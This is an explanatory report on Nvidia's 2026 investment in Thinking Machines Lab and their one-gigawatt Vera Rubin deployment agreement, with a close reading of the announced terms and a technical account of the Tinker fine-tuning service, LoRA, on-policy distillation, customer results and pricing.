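# Nvidia's investment in Thinking Machines Lab and their one-gigawatt Vera Rubin agreement

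## The two companies and how AI computing is measured

On March 10, 2026, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab announced a multiyear partnership. Nvidia is the main supplier of the processors on which companies build and run artificial intelligence. Thinking Machines Lab is a San Francisco startup that was then about a year old. Its founder and chief executive, Mira Murati, was previously chief technology officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Thinking Machines agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers, starting in early 2027. Nvidia also made what the two companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, but they declined to disclose the size of the stake, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*.

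Nvidia is therefore both a supplier to Thinking Machines and one of its owners. When a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees a customer, the arrangement is called vendor financing. Critics use the harsher term "circular financing" when the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Whether that term fits here depends mostly on what the computers cost and who else is paying for them.

### Thinking Machines Lab

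Murati unveiled the company on February 18, 2025. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025) described its leadership team as "stacked with former colleagues" from OpenAI. By then, about 30 researchers and engineers had joined from OpenAI, Meta, the French company Mistral and other competitors. Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* lists John Schulman among the founding team. He cofounded OpenAI and worked briefly at its rival Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Nvidia invested in its first large funding round in 2025.

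At the launch, the company said it wanted to build "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively". Multimodal systems handle images or sound as well as text. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) contrasted the company's aim with those of other companies started by former OpenAI executives, such as Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which were more single-mindedly committed to AI more powerful than humans. A year later, Murati described the Nvidia deal in similar terms, saying the partnership would help the company "build AI that people can shape and make their own".

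A company could pursue that aim with far less than a gigawatt of computing by selling tools for adapting models that others have trained. Up to March 2026, Thinking Machines had released only one product, Tinker, which is roughly this kind of tool. Axios therefore took the size of the commitment as a sign that Murati means to compete with the largest laboratories at the frontier, the industry's term for the most capable models of the day.

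By the time of the deal, the staff had grown from about 30 to roughly 120, but the company had lost three cofounders in about four months. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. On January 14, 2026, Murati said the company had parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Less than an hour later, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that Zoph and another cofounder, Luke Metz, were returning to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, was going back with them.

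Meta kept hiring from the company after that. Joshua Gross, a founding engineer who had built Tinker, joined Meta in March 2026. On April 21, The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, while Business Insider put the number at seven at about the same time. The counts may differ because "founding member" can mean either an official cofounder or anyone in the first group of employees. In July, the researcher Lilian Weng also returned to OpenAI, after months of serious illness (Ramesh, 2026).

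Some of this turnover is normal in the AI industry at present. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz moved again in August, from OpenAI to Meta, and *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch was on his way out of Meta in September. A source close to Thinking Machines told Axios that the company had hired more people from top laboratories than it had lost to rivals. Such a source may be biased, but public profiles lend the claim some support. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*, an article from late April 2026 based partly on a review of LinkedIn pages, found that the startup appeared to have hired more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. One of them is Soumith Chintala, Zoph's successor as chief technology officer, who spent 11 years at Meta and cofounded PyTorch, the software framework used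 in most AI research. Still, the value of a company with one product and 120 employees depends largely on its people, and a backer in March 2026 was buying a share in a team that had just changed considerably.

### Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993. Its early business was graphics chips for computer games, and the name of its main product, the graphics processing unit (GPU), dates from that time. Huang ran the company for 33 years and spoke for it when it announced the Thinking Machines deal. He resigned on November 12, 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is now interim chief executive, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*.

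Games are now a small part of Nvidia's business. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center equipment brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93 percent according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gross margin was just under 75 percent, which means Nvidia kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying the direct cost of what it sold. Net income was $65.3 billion.

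Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relayed a report that Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. Nvidia's share would be roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion, which is a very large sum for a startup but about what Nvidia earns in four days.

Nvidia divides its buyers into two groups in its accounts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, reports $60.1 billion in sales to "hyperscale" customers, the companies that run the world's largest data centers. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds (companies that buy GPUs to rent them out), industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to this second group grew 195 percent in a year, compared with 110 percent for the whole data-center business.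 A laboratory like Thinking Machines could be the end user of products sold to either group. If it rents its machines from a big cloud company, Nvidia counts the cloud company as the buyer.

Nvidia has a reason to want such laboratories well funded, beyond any return on its shares in them. Its supply commitments, or promises to buy from its own suppliers, rose to $390 billion from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so it needs its customers to keep ordering. One way to help is to invest in them, as Nvidia has done with several AI companies, including Thinking Machines.

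### From a processor to a gigawatt

An AI model answers a question by doing a huge number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor, or CPU, works quickly through a few complicated tasks. A GPU is much better suited to AI because it does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. But a leading model is too large to fit in one GPU's memory, and training the largest models on a single GPU would take centuries.

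Nvidia sells GPUs by the rack, a metal frame a little taller than a person. The rack discussed here, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, with rows of many such racks, a network connecting them, and a great deal of power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, backup batteries, pumps and chillers. Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove for as long as the machines run.

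The industry used to count its computing in GPUs, but a new GPU may do several times the work of one from a few years earlier, so the number of chips means little unless one knows which chips they are. Builders also have to settle the power supply long before they choose the machines. A grid connection can take years to arrange and then limits what the building can run, whereas newer racks may replace the ones inside after a few years. A site's power capacity doesn't show how much computing its chips can do, but it stays fixed when the chips change.

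One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor or the average demand of some 800,000 American homes. It is more than eight megawatts for each employee Thinking Machines had in March 2026. Axios noted at the time that only the largest AI laboratories had come near this scale.

Measuring AI computing in gigawatts has two weaknesses. First, a gigawatt measures electrical power, not computing, so if new chips do twice as much work per watt, a gigawatt of them does twice as much work as a gigawatt of the old ones. Second, it is often unclear whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers. Suppose that for every 100 watts that reach the computers, cooling and electrical losses take another 25. A site with a one-gigawatt grid connection can then power only 800 megawatts of computers. That is a fifth less than if the gigawatt covered the computers alone,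 and the equipment is expensive enough that the difference is worth a lot of money.

### What the computers do

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, software feeds in a passage of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions, repeating this across trillions of tokens. Serving, which engineers also call inference, means running the finished model for users without changing its weights. Thinking Machines wants its gigawatt for both purposes. It has to pay for training before it earns any revenue from the model, and its serving costs then rise as it gains customers.

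Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing the data used to train it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task or on a customer's own material. It is cheap because the expensive general training has already been done. It is the most direct way for customers to make a model "their own", in Murati's phrase.

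Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of the model's many smaller networks, called experts. A model might have a trillion parameters in total but use only 50 billion for any one token. It then needs about as much arithmetic per token as a 50-billion-parameter model, but the machines must still hold all trillion parameters in memory. Tightly linked racks sell so well partly because they let experts on different GPUs exchange results fast enough.

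### Valuations before and after an investment

The price of a stake in a private company depends on the company's valuation, which people often quote without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the investment. Suppose two friends own a café with a pre-money valuation of $90,000, and a third person invests $10,000. The café is then worth $100,000, and the newcomer owns 10 percent of it. If $90,000 had been the post-money valuation, the café would have been worth $80,000 before the investment, and the same $10,000 would have bought about 11 percent.

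New investors' share of a company is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the company's proposed valuation at at least $40 billion "before the investment", so the figure is pre-money. If investors put in $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, they would own a ninth of a company worth $45 billion. If the $40 billion were post-money, the same investment would buy an eighth.

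## What Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab agreed in March 2026

The contract between Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab is private. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) published an announcement of about 230 words on March 10, and Nvidia posted almost the same text on its blog. More than half of the announcement is quotations from Jensen Huang and Mira Murati and a closing paragraph about shared aims. Four sentences describe the terms, and most of them commit the companies to rather little.

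### The announcement, clause by clause

The companies announced "a multi-year strategic partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt" of Vera Rubin systems. That wording doesn't specify which company will deploy them. Reporters assumed it was Thinking Machines, and they were almost certainly right, because the systems are to support its "frontier model training" and its products for customers. It is still unclear who pays for them, because a company can deploy machines it has bought or leased, or machines that somebody else runs for it.

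The most definite phrase in the announcement is "at least one gigawatt", which sets a minimum but no maximum. It is unclear whether the gigawatt covers a whole site or only the computers in it. The companies gave no date by which all of it has to be running, and "multi-year" could mean two years or ten. If it means five, Thinking Machines could install 50 megawatts in 2027 and most of the rest in 2031 and still comply with the announcement.

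The companies wrote that deployment is "targeted for early next year", meaning early 2027. The date is a target rather than a promise, and it could apply to the first machines or to all of them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) described the chips to be deployed early in the year as providing the full gigawatt. Reuters' *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal* (2026) reported that deployment would only start then, as did Axios. It is much more plausible that deployment would only start in early 2027, because hardly anyone has switched on a gigawatt of AI computers within a few months, and the companies would have little need for a multi-year partnership if they could do so.

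Reuters also reported that the computing power would go primarily to training, but the companies listed both training and customer products without giving either priority. The split matters to an investor because only running products for customers brings in revenue directly.

The companies also announced joint work on "training and serving systems for NVIDIA architectures". Axios took this to mean optimizing Thinking Machines' products for Nvidia's chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) noted that the companies hadn't specified whether the systems would be software or hardware, though "serving system" usually means the software that spreads the work of running a model across many GPUs. The companies didn't announce a budget, staff or finished product for this work. They also didn't call it exclusive, so as far as the announcement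 goes, Thinking Machines can still use chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival and one of the startup's earlier investors.

The aim to "broaden access to frontier AI and open models" for businesses, research institutions and scientists is harder to read as an obligation. The companies did not say whose models they meant, or whether wider access meant lower prices, donated computing or published weights. Thinking Machines did not release a model of its own until July, when it published the weights of Inkling. By September, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia was presenting its involvement as support for American developers of open-source AI. These events are consistent with that aim, but the clause did not require Thinking Machines to publish Inkling's weights.

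The companies used the past tense only for the investment, writing that Nvidia "has also made a significant investment in Thinking Machines Lab" to support its long-term growth. Nvidia had therefore committed to the investment by March 10, while the gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems was a plan and still is. Nvidia may not have paid the full amount by then, since investors often sign for a sum and pay it in stages. SiliconANGLE called the investment a "cash infusion", but the companies did not say that it was in cash. For a startup with one product, "significant" could mean $100 million or $3 billion.

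### What the companies kept private

The companies did not disclose the price of the machines, the size of Nvidia's investment, the valuation at which it invested, or any rights that came with its shares, such as a board seat. Without the price and the size of the investment, outsiders cannot compare what Nvidia put in with what it stands to get back in sales. If the machines cost $30 billion, an investment of $500 million would cover less than 2 percent of the price and would look like a modest discount to a promising customer. With an investment of $10 billion, Nvidia would be funding a third of the purchase of its own machines.

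The companies also did not name a site or a source of electricity, or say who would own the machines, who would operate them or how many would arrive each year. They did not say what happens if Thinking Machines decides it needs less than a gigawatt or cannot pay for it. A contract of this size would normally cover that in detail, perhaps with a cancellation fee or a right to postpone deliveries.

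The companies did not disclose whether or how the investment was tied to the hardware, and this omission matters most for the charge of circular financing. Nvidia might have agreed to invest only if Thinking Machines took a gigawatt of its systems, or to release the money in stages as the machines went into service. It might equally have invested without conditions, expecting the startup to choose Nvidia's hardware anyway, as most AI companies do.

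Wilson Sonsini (2026), the firm that represented Thinking Machines, announced two days later that it had advised on "both the partnership and the investment", which it called "transactions". One team of its lawyers handled both. The plural suggests separate agreements, and the shared team and date suggest that the parties negotiated them together. But a single sentence can make one contract conditional on another, so the notice doesn't show whether these two are linked.

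Some news reports linked the investment to the hardware deal more closely than the companies did. Reuters described a partnership under which Thinking Machines would receive the investment and procure the processors, and SiliconANGLE wrote that Nvidia had invested "as part of a partnership". The companies wrote only that Nvidia had "also" invested. The investment may have been a term of the hardware deal, as readers of the coverage could easily conclude, but the companies have not said so.

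### Supplying, purchasing and using

News outlets covering the announcement differed on what Thinking Machines had agreed to do. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia "will supply chips", which is accurate whoever buys them. Reuters used "procure", which usually means buy but can also mean obtain in other ways. Axios reported that the startup had "committed to use" a gigawatt of computing.

SiliconANGLE made the strongest claim, reporting that Thinking Machines "will purchase" at least a gigawatt's worth of hardware from Nvidia and that the companies had revealed purchases worth billions of dollars. Neither company's version of the announcement mentions a purchase or a price. The companies may have told reporters more than they published, but it seems likelier that the writer took deploying to mean buying.

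The Financial Times reported that the chip supply alone was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). This figure comes from a press report and is not a disclosed term. It is plausible, since Huang had earlier put the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at up to $50 billion. But it is weak evidence about the contract, because anyone could have derived "tens of billions" from Huang's estimate. It also describes the value of the chips, not the amount Thinking Machines has promised to pay.

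Buying a machine, leasing it and using it through a cloud provider expose a startup to different risks. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and lasts five years. Ignoring electricity and staff, a company could buy it, lease it for the full five years at $25,000 a year, or pay a cloud provider $35,000 for each year it wants one. Suppose the company's product fails after two years and it no longer needs the machine. If newer chips have pushed the resale price down to $20,000, a company that bought the machine would lose $80,000 by selling it. A company with the lease has paid $50,000 and still owes $75,000. A cloud customer has paid $70,000 and owes nothing more.

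If the product succeeds and the company needs the machine for all five years, buying costs $100,000, leasing $125,000 and the cloud $175,000. Buying is cheapest for a company that is sure of its needs, but it requires all the money on the first day, and a startup tends not to have it. A lease spreads out the payments and leaves the resale risk with the machine's owner, but it commits the company for a long time.

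A commitment to use computing capacity can be as strict as a lease. Cloud companies often require large customers to pay for the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it, and a provider that had to install a gigawatt of new machines for one startup would probably insist on this. The commitment Axios described would be little more than an intention unless it included such a term, in which case Thinking Machines Lab would owe many billions of dollars.

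Separate contracts can also cover the building and the machines. OpenAI, for example, is leasing a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A tenant on such a campus might own the racks inside or rent those as well.

Thinking Machines already uses some Nvidia chips that another company operates. In September 2026 it signed a contract worth $65 million a year with Crusoe, a data center company, to serve models to users. Crusoe operates and maintains a dedicated group of computers with Nvidia's B200 chips, which are a generation older than Rubin. Thinking Machines provides the models and sets the requirements, while Crusoe handles the rest and guarantees a level of service, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). The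 models include Inkling and two versions of GLM, another developer's model family.

These arrangements differ in who owes Nvidia money. If Thinking Machines buys the racks, Nvidia depends on payment from a young company that it has helped fund. If a cloud company buys the racks and rents them out, the cloud company pays Nvidia and takes on the risk that Thinking Machines can't pay its rent. Nvidia's investment could still return to it as sales, but indirectly, through that rent.

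### The deployment since March

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a site for the one-gigawatt deployment, a company to host it, a first delivery or a change to its schedule. In September, The Next Web still gave early 2027 as the target for the first deployment and described the size of the March investment as undisclosed. Thinking Machines had added nothing to its own announcement by November 10.

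The hardware looks less likely to cause a delay than it did in March, when Vera Rubin was still an upcoming product. On August 26, when Nvidia published its quarterly results, Huang described it as "now in full production". Thinking Machines may still get its racks late, since much larger customers want the same machines.

The computing contracts that Thinking Machines has announced since March are not the start of the one-gigawatt deployment. In April it expanded its use of Google's cloud, as SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) reported. The Crusoe contract is for older chips and is much smaller than a gigawatt. Most of those chips will be in Crusoe's Spark data centers, which each draw one megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026).

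The lack of a named site is weak evidence of trouble, even with the target date only weeks away. Data center companies often keep their customers' names confidential, and a first deployment could be a few dozen racks in part of an existing building. A company that signed in March 2026 could hardly find land, obtain a large grid connection and build its own data center by early 2027. If Thinking Machines meets its target, the first racks will most likely go into a facility that another company had already built or begun.

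## Tinker, the service for customizing models

Tinker, the only product Thinking Machines Lab had when Nvidia invested, is a cloud service for fine-tuning models. The customer brings the data and the training method, and Thinking Machines supplies the GPUs and the software that runs them. The company released Tinker in October 2025 for models of many sizes, including very large mixture-of-experts models, as InfoQ reported in *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). It dropped the waiting list that December, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* (2025).

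### How a customer trains a model

To fine-tune a large model, a company used to have to find GPUs, hire people to run them, set up the software and work out why runs had failed, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). With Tinker, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The program contains the data, the rule for scoring the model's output and the order of the steps. When a step needs heavy computation, the program sends a request to Thinking Machines, which runs the step on its cluster. The company's documentation, *Tinker*, lists a handful of basic requests.

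Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claim letters as its most experienced staff would, and has 10,000 letters they have already sorted. The insurer's program names a base model and calls `forward_backward` with a batch of 64 letters and their correct labels. The cluster runs the letters through the model and compares the answers with the labels to compute the loss, a single number that is higher when the answers are worse. It then works backward through the model to compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each trainable value would affect the loss.

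The next call, `optim_step`, adjusts every trainable value slightly to lower the loss. The program repeats the two calls for each remaining batch of 64 letters. Occasionally it calls `sample`, which generates text from the partly trained model, so that the insurer can test the model on letters not used in training. `save_state` stores the result. The insurer can also download the trained weights and run them wherever it likes.

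Reinforcement learning relies more on sampling. In this kind of training, the model has no correct answers to copy. It attempts each task several times, the customer's program gives each attempt a reward, and the next update makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely.

Tinker's customers control the training method as well as the data, whereas many fine-tuning services take a file of examples and return a finished model. That control suits researchers, but Tinker is not much use to a business with nobody who can write a training program.

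### Why customers can share one base model

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021 that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers, *x*, multiplies it by a matrix, *W*, and passes on the result, *Wx*. Take a *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds 67,108,864 weights. Full fine-tuning may change every one of them, which amounts to adding another matrix of the same size:

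*W′* = *W* + Δ*W*

LoRA keeps *W* fixed and requires the added matrix to be the product of two thin ones:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

*B* has 8,192 rows but only 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 8,192 columns. The number 32 is the rank, which the customer chooses; it is the value in the sample code of Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*. Each thin matrix holds 262,144 values, so training adjusts 524,288 values instead of 67 million, or about 0.8 percent. (In practice a constant also multiplies *BA*. It affects the speed of training but not the count.)

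The saving limits the changes *BA* can make to *W*. Although *BA* is as large as *W*, each of its columns is a mixture of the same 32 columns of *B*. This is a bit like editing a photograph with 32 sliders instead of retouching it pixel by pixel. Training starts with *B* full of zeros, so the customer begins with exactly the base model, which then changes gradually.

Because *W* never changes, the output of a customized layer splits into two parts:

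*W′x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

Every customer uses the same *W*, and only *A* and *B* differ. A cluster can therefore multiply text from a hundred customers together by one copy of *W* and add each customer's own correction. At two bytes per weight, *W* takes up 134 megabytes of memory, and each customer's *A* and *B* take up about one megabyte. A hundred separate copies of *W* would need 13.4 gigabytes, while one shared copy and a hundred pairs of *A* and *B* need about 0.24 gigabytes.

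LoRA also reduces the memory and arithmetic needed for training. Full fine-tuning must store a gradient and some running averages for every weight, so it usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Training with LoRA takes only slightly more GPUs than running the model. For an *N* by *N* matrix *W*, full fine-tuning takes *N*² multiplications per token to compute the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers and *N*² to compute the gradient of *W*. LoRA skips the gradient of *W* and adds 6*NR* multiplications for the thin matrices, where *R* is the rank. In the example, LoRA takes 136 million multiplications per token instead of 201 million, or about 67 percent as many.

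### When LoRA is good enough

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested whether LoRA produces worse models than full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families both ways, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They repeated each comparison at many learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, because a badly chosen rate can make a good method look poor. They used one dataset for instruction following and another for reasoning.

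High-rank LoRA lowered the loss at nearly the same pace as full fine-tuning on both datasets. Low-rank LoRA kept up for a while and then fell behind, sooner the lower the rank was, as one would expect if the thin matrices were running out of capacity. LoRA also did worse with large batches of examples, and a higher rank didn't help. It did worse, too, when the researchers followed many earlier users in adding it only to the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. Adding it to every layer fixed this last problem.

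More surprisingly, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on math problems even at rank 1, where *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. Schulman and his colleagues explain this by how little information the training provides. An attempt graded only as right or wrong conveys at most about one bit. They trained on roughly 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which yields at most about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million trainable values, more than enough to store that information.

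Outside tests support part of this. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, using 6,400 examples for the supervised part. It also found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when data is limited, and that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The test reveals little about how much data LoRA can handle before it falls behind, but researchers already agreed that it does so on very large datasets. Other toolmakers have used the findings. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce them in the company's own training library, and kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* describes adding LoRA to another library and training with it on several reinforcement-learning tasks.

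LoRA is therefore a reasonable choice for Tinker customers who have a few thousand expert judgments or a task that a program can score, but a poor one for those who want to teach a model a large new body of knowledge.

### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning is slow if it conveys only one bit per attempt. When a model writes a 2,000-token solution and gets the wrong answer, the feedback shows that the solution failed but not where. Training the model, called the student, to copy the solutions of a stronger model, the teacher, gives feedback on every token. However, the student then trains only on positions that a good solver reaches, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

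Kevin Lu and his colleagues combined the two approaches in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The student writes its own solution, and the teacher grades each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. The reward for a token is

log *p*(teacher) − log *p*(student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher would have given it 5 percent, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.50, or about −2.3, and the student becomes less likely to write that token in that position. If both gave it 50 percent, the reward is zero and nothing changes.

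The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training to copy a teacher model's solutions to 400,000 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 percent. Reaching 70 percent by copying alone would have taken about 2 million problems and 9 times as much computing if the teacher's solutions already existed, or 30 times as much if they had to be generated. These multiples are rough because the 2 million is an extrapolation. But the Qwen team had earlier compared two completed runs, in which 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6 percent and 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4 percent.

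In another experiment, closer to what a business would want, they trained Qwen3-8B on Thinking Machines' internal documents. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 43 percent, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85 to 45. When ordinary chat made up 30 percent of the training data, the scores were 36 and 79. The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the scores rose to 41 and 83. With LoRA alone, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

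Later researchers are more cautious about the method. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identified two conditions for success: the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student saw in training. A higher score alone is not enough, which fits the mathematics experiment, where a teacher with 8 billion parameters worked slightly better than one with 32 billion. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues consider it unclear when token-by-token grading helps and when it does harm. A Tinker customer would be wise to try several teachers before paying for a long run.

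### What customers have achieved

The most detailed customer result comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater, which wanted a model to pick out what its analysts should read. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) covers six tasks, such as deciding whether an article is both relevant and interesting to an investor who follows whole economies. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got about half the answers right with simple instructions and about three quarters with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. The best reached 78.2 percent; according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*, it was OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Bridgewater's own model, Qwen3-235B fine-tuned on Tinker, reached 84.7 percent at about a fourteenth of the cost per task.

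Bridgewater put much of the work into the labels. It first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong. It trained a model on them, had the model relabel the same documents, and sent its investors only the documents where the new and original labels disagreed. Bridgewater also changed the training method. Using examples from only one task in each batch and rotating through the tasks improved accuracy by 12.1 percent over mixing tasks together, and replacing the standard loss function improved it by 10.1 percent. A service that only accepts a file of examples would probably not have allowed either change.

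Bridgewater measured all of this itself, on documents it had kept out of the training. The Decoder, in *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, pointed out that both companies have an interest in a good result. A later Bridgewater project with Thinking Machines used a public benchmark for turning ordinary questions into database queries, which is easier for outsiders to check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, gave baselines of 82 percent for the best AI system on the leaderboard and about 93 percent for people.

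Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, used Tinker to train a model that estimates the probability of world events. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were already known. In Mantic's own test on questions from a 2025 tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other general models tested. The scale is logarithmic, with 0 for always answering 50 percent and 100 for perfect foresight. The gain is useful but modest, roughly like going from a forecaster who always gives the true outcome a 65 percent probability to one who gives it 69 percent. It also depended on Mantic's research system, which collects background on each question. Without that system and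 Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had the largest gains. It built its SWE-2 Flash model on Inkling-Small, one of Thinking Machines' own open-weight models. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that, in Cognition's own tests, the score rose from 3.2 to 24.0 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, and from 0.9 to 20.0 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These gains probably didn't come from Tinker. Cognition doesn't mention the service, and before reinforcement learning it trained on a few trillion tokens, far more than LoRA suits. The gains are better evidence that other companies can build on Thinking Machines' models, though Thinking Machines earns nothing directly when somebody downloads one.

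### Prices, revenue and rivals

Tinker charges by the token, with separate prices for reading a prompt, generating an answer and training. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from a mid-November 2026 version of Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*.

| Base model | Active parameters | Reading | Generating | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.6 billion | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
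| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 17 billion | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Inkling | 41 billion | 1.87 | 4.68 | 5.61 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 104 billion | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

A single job is cheap at these prices. Mantic had its model attempt each question eight times, so one pass through 10,000 questions takes 80,000 attempts. If each attempt involves 5,000 tokens of prompt and 5,000 of answer, reading the prompts costs $132, generating the answers $336 and training $590, for a total of a little over $1,000.

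Training jobs on Tinker are cheap, which makes it hard to build a large business on training alone. Thinking Machines does not appear to have published any revenue figure for Tinker, and Sacra's investor profile of the company, *Thinking Machines*, contains none. To bring in $1 billion a year from training at the Inkling price, Tinker would have to process about 178 trillion tokens a year, roughly four times the 45 trillion on which the company trained Inkling itself. Running finished models is a likelier source of large revenue, because customers pay each time they use a model. Tinker's service for running models is still in beta and covers only the Inkling models. Tinker is also a weak reason to want a gigawatt of computers, because LoRA lets many customers share a small number of them.

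Customers can leave Tinker easily because they can download their weights and run almost the same program on several rival services. Baseten sells a training service called Loops whose main calls have the same names as Tinker's. Together AI's *API Reference* lists the same basic calls, with full fine-tuning available as well as LoRA. AgentScope documents a server that accepts Tinker-style requests.

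Rivals' prices are hard to compare, and most comparisons come from companies with something to sell. Together AI charges $4.20 per million tokens for basic fine-tuning of a Qwen model with 10 billion active parameters, while Tinker charges $1.73 for Inkling-Small, which has 12 billion. But Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly. Huynh was writing for the cloud company Beam, but the estimate is plausible because small models need little of the engineering that Tinker saves its customers.

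Fireworks AI, another rival, argues that Tinker gets expensive for agents that work in many turns, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and adds 1,000 tokens per turn, it reads 230,000 tokens over 20 turns and 860,000 over 40. The arithmetic is right, but Fireworks assumes that Tinker charges full price for every repeated token. Tinker currently discounts recently read text by 80 to 90 percent for most models, which removes much of the extra cost.

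### Customized models against stronger general ones

Thinking Machines Lab is betting heavily that businesses will want their own models. When it released Inkling, the company conceded that stronger models existed and presented Inkling as a good base for customization. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) called this a different bet from the one many AI labs are making. In the company's view, few businesses had customized models because there was no good service for doing so, not because customization had little value.

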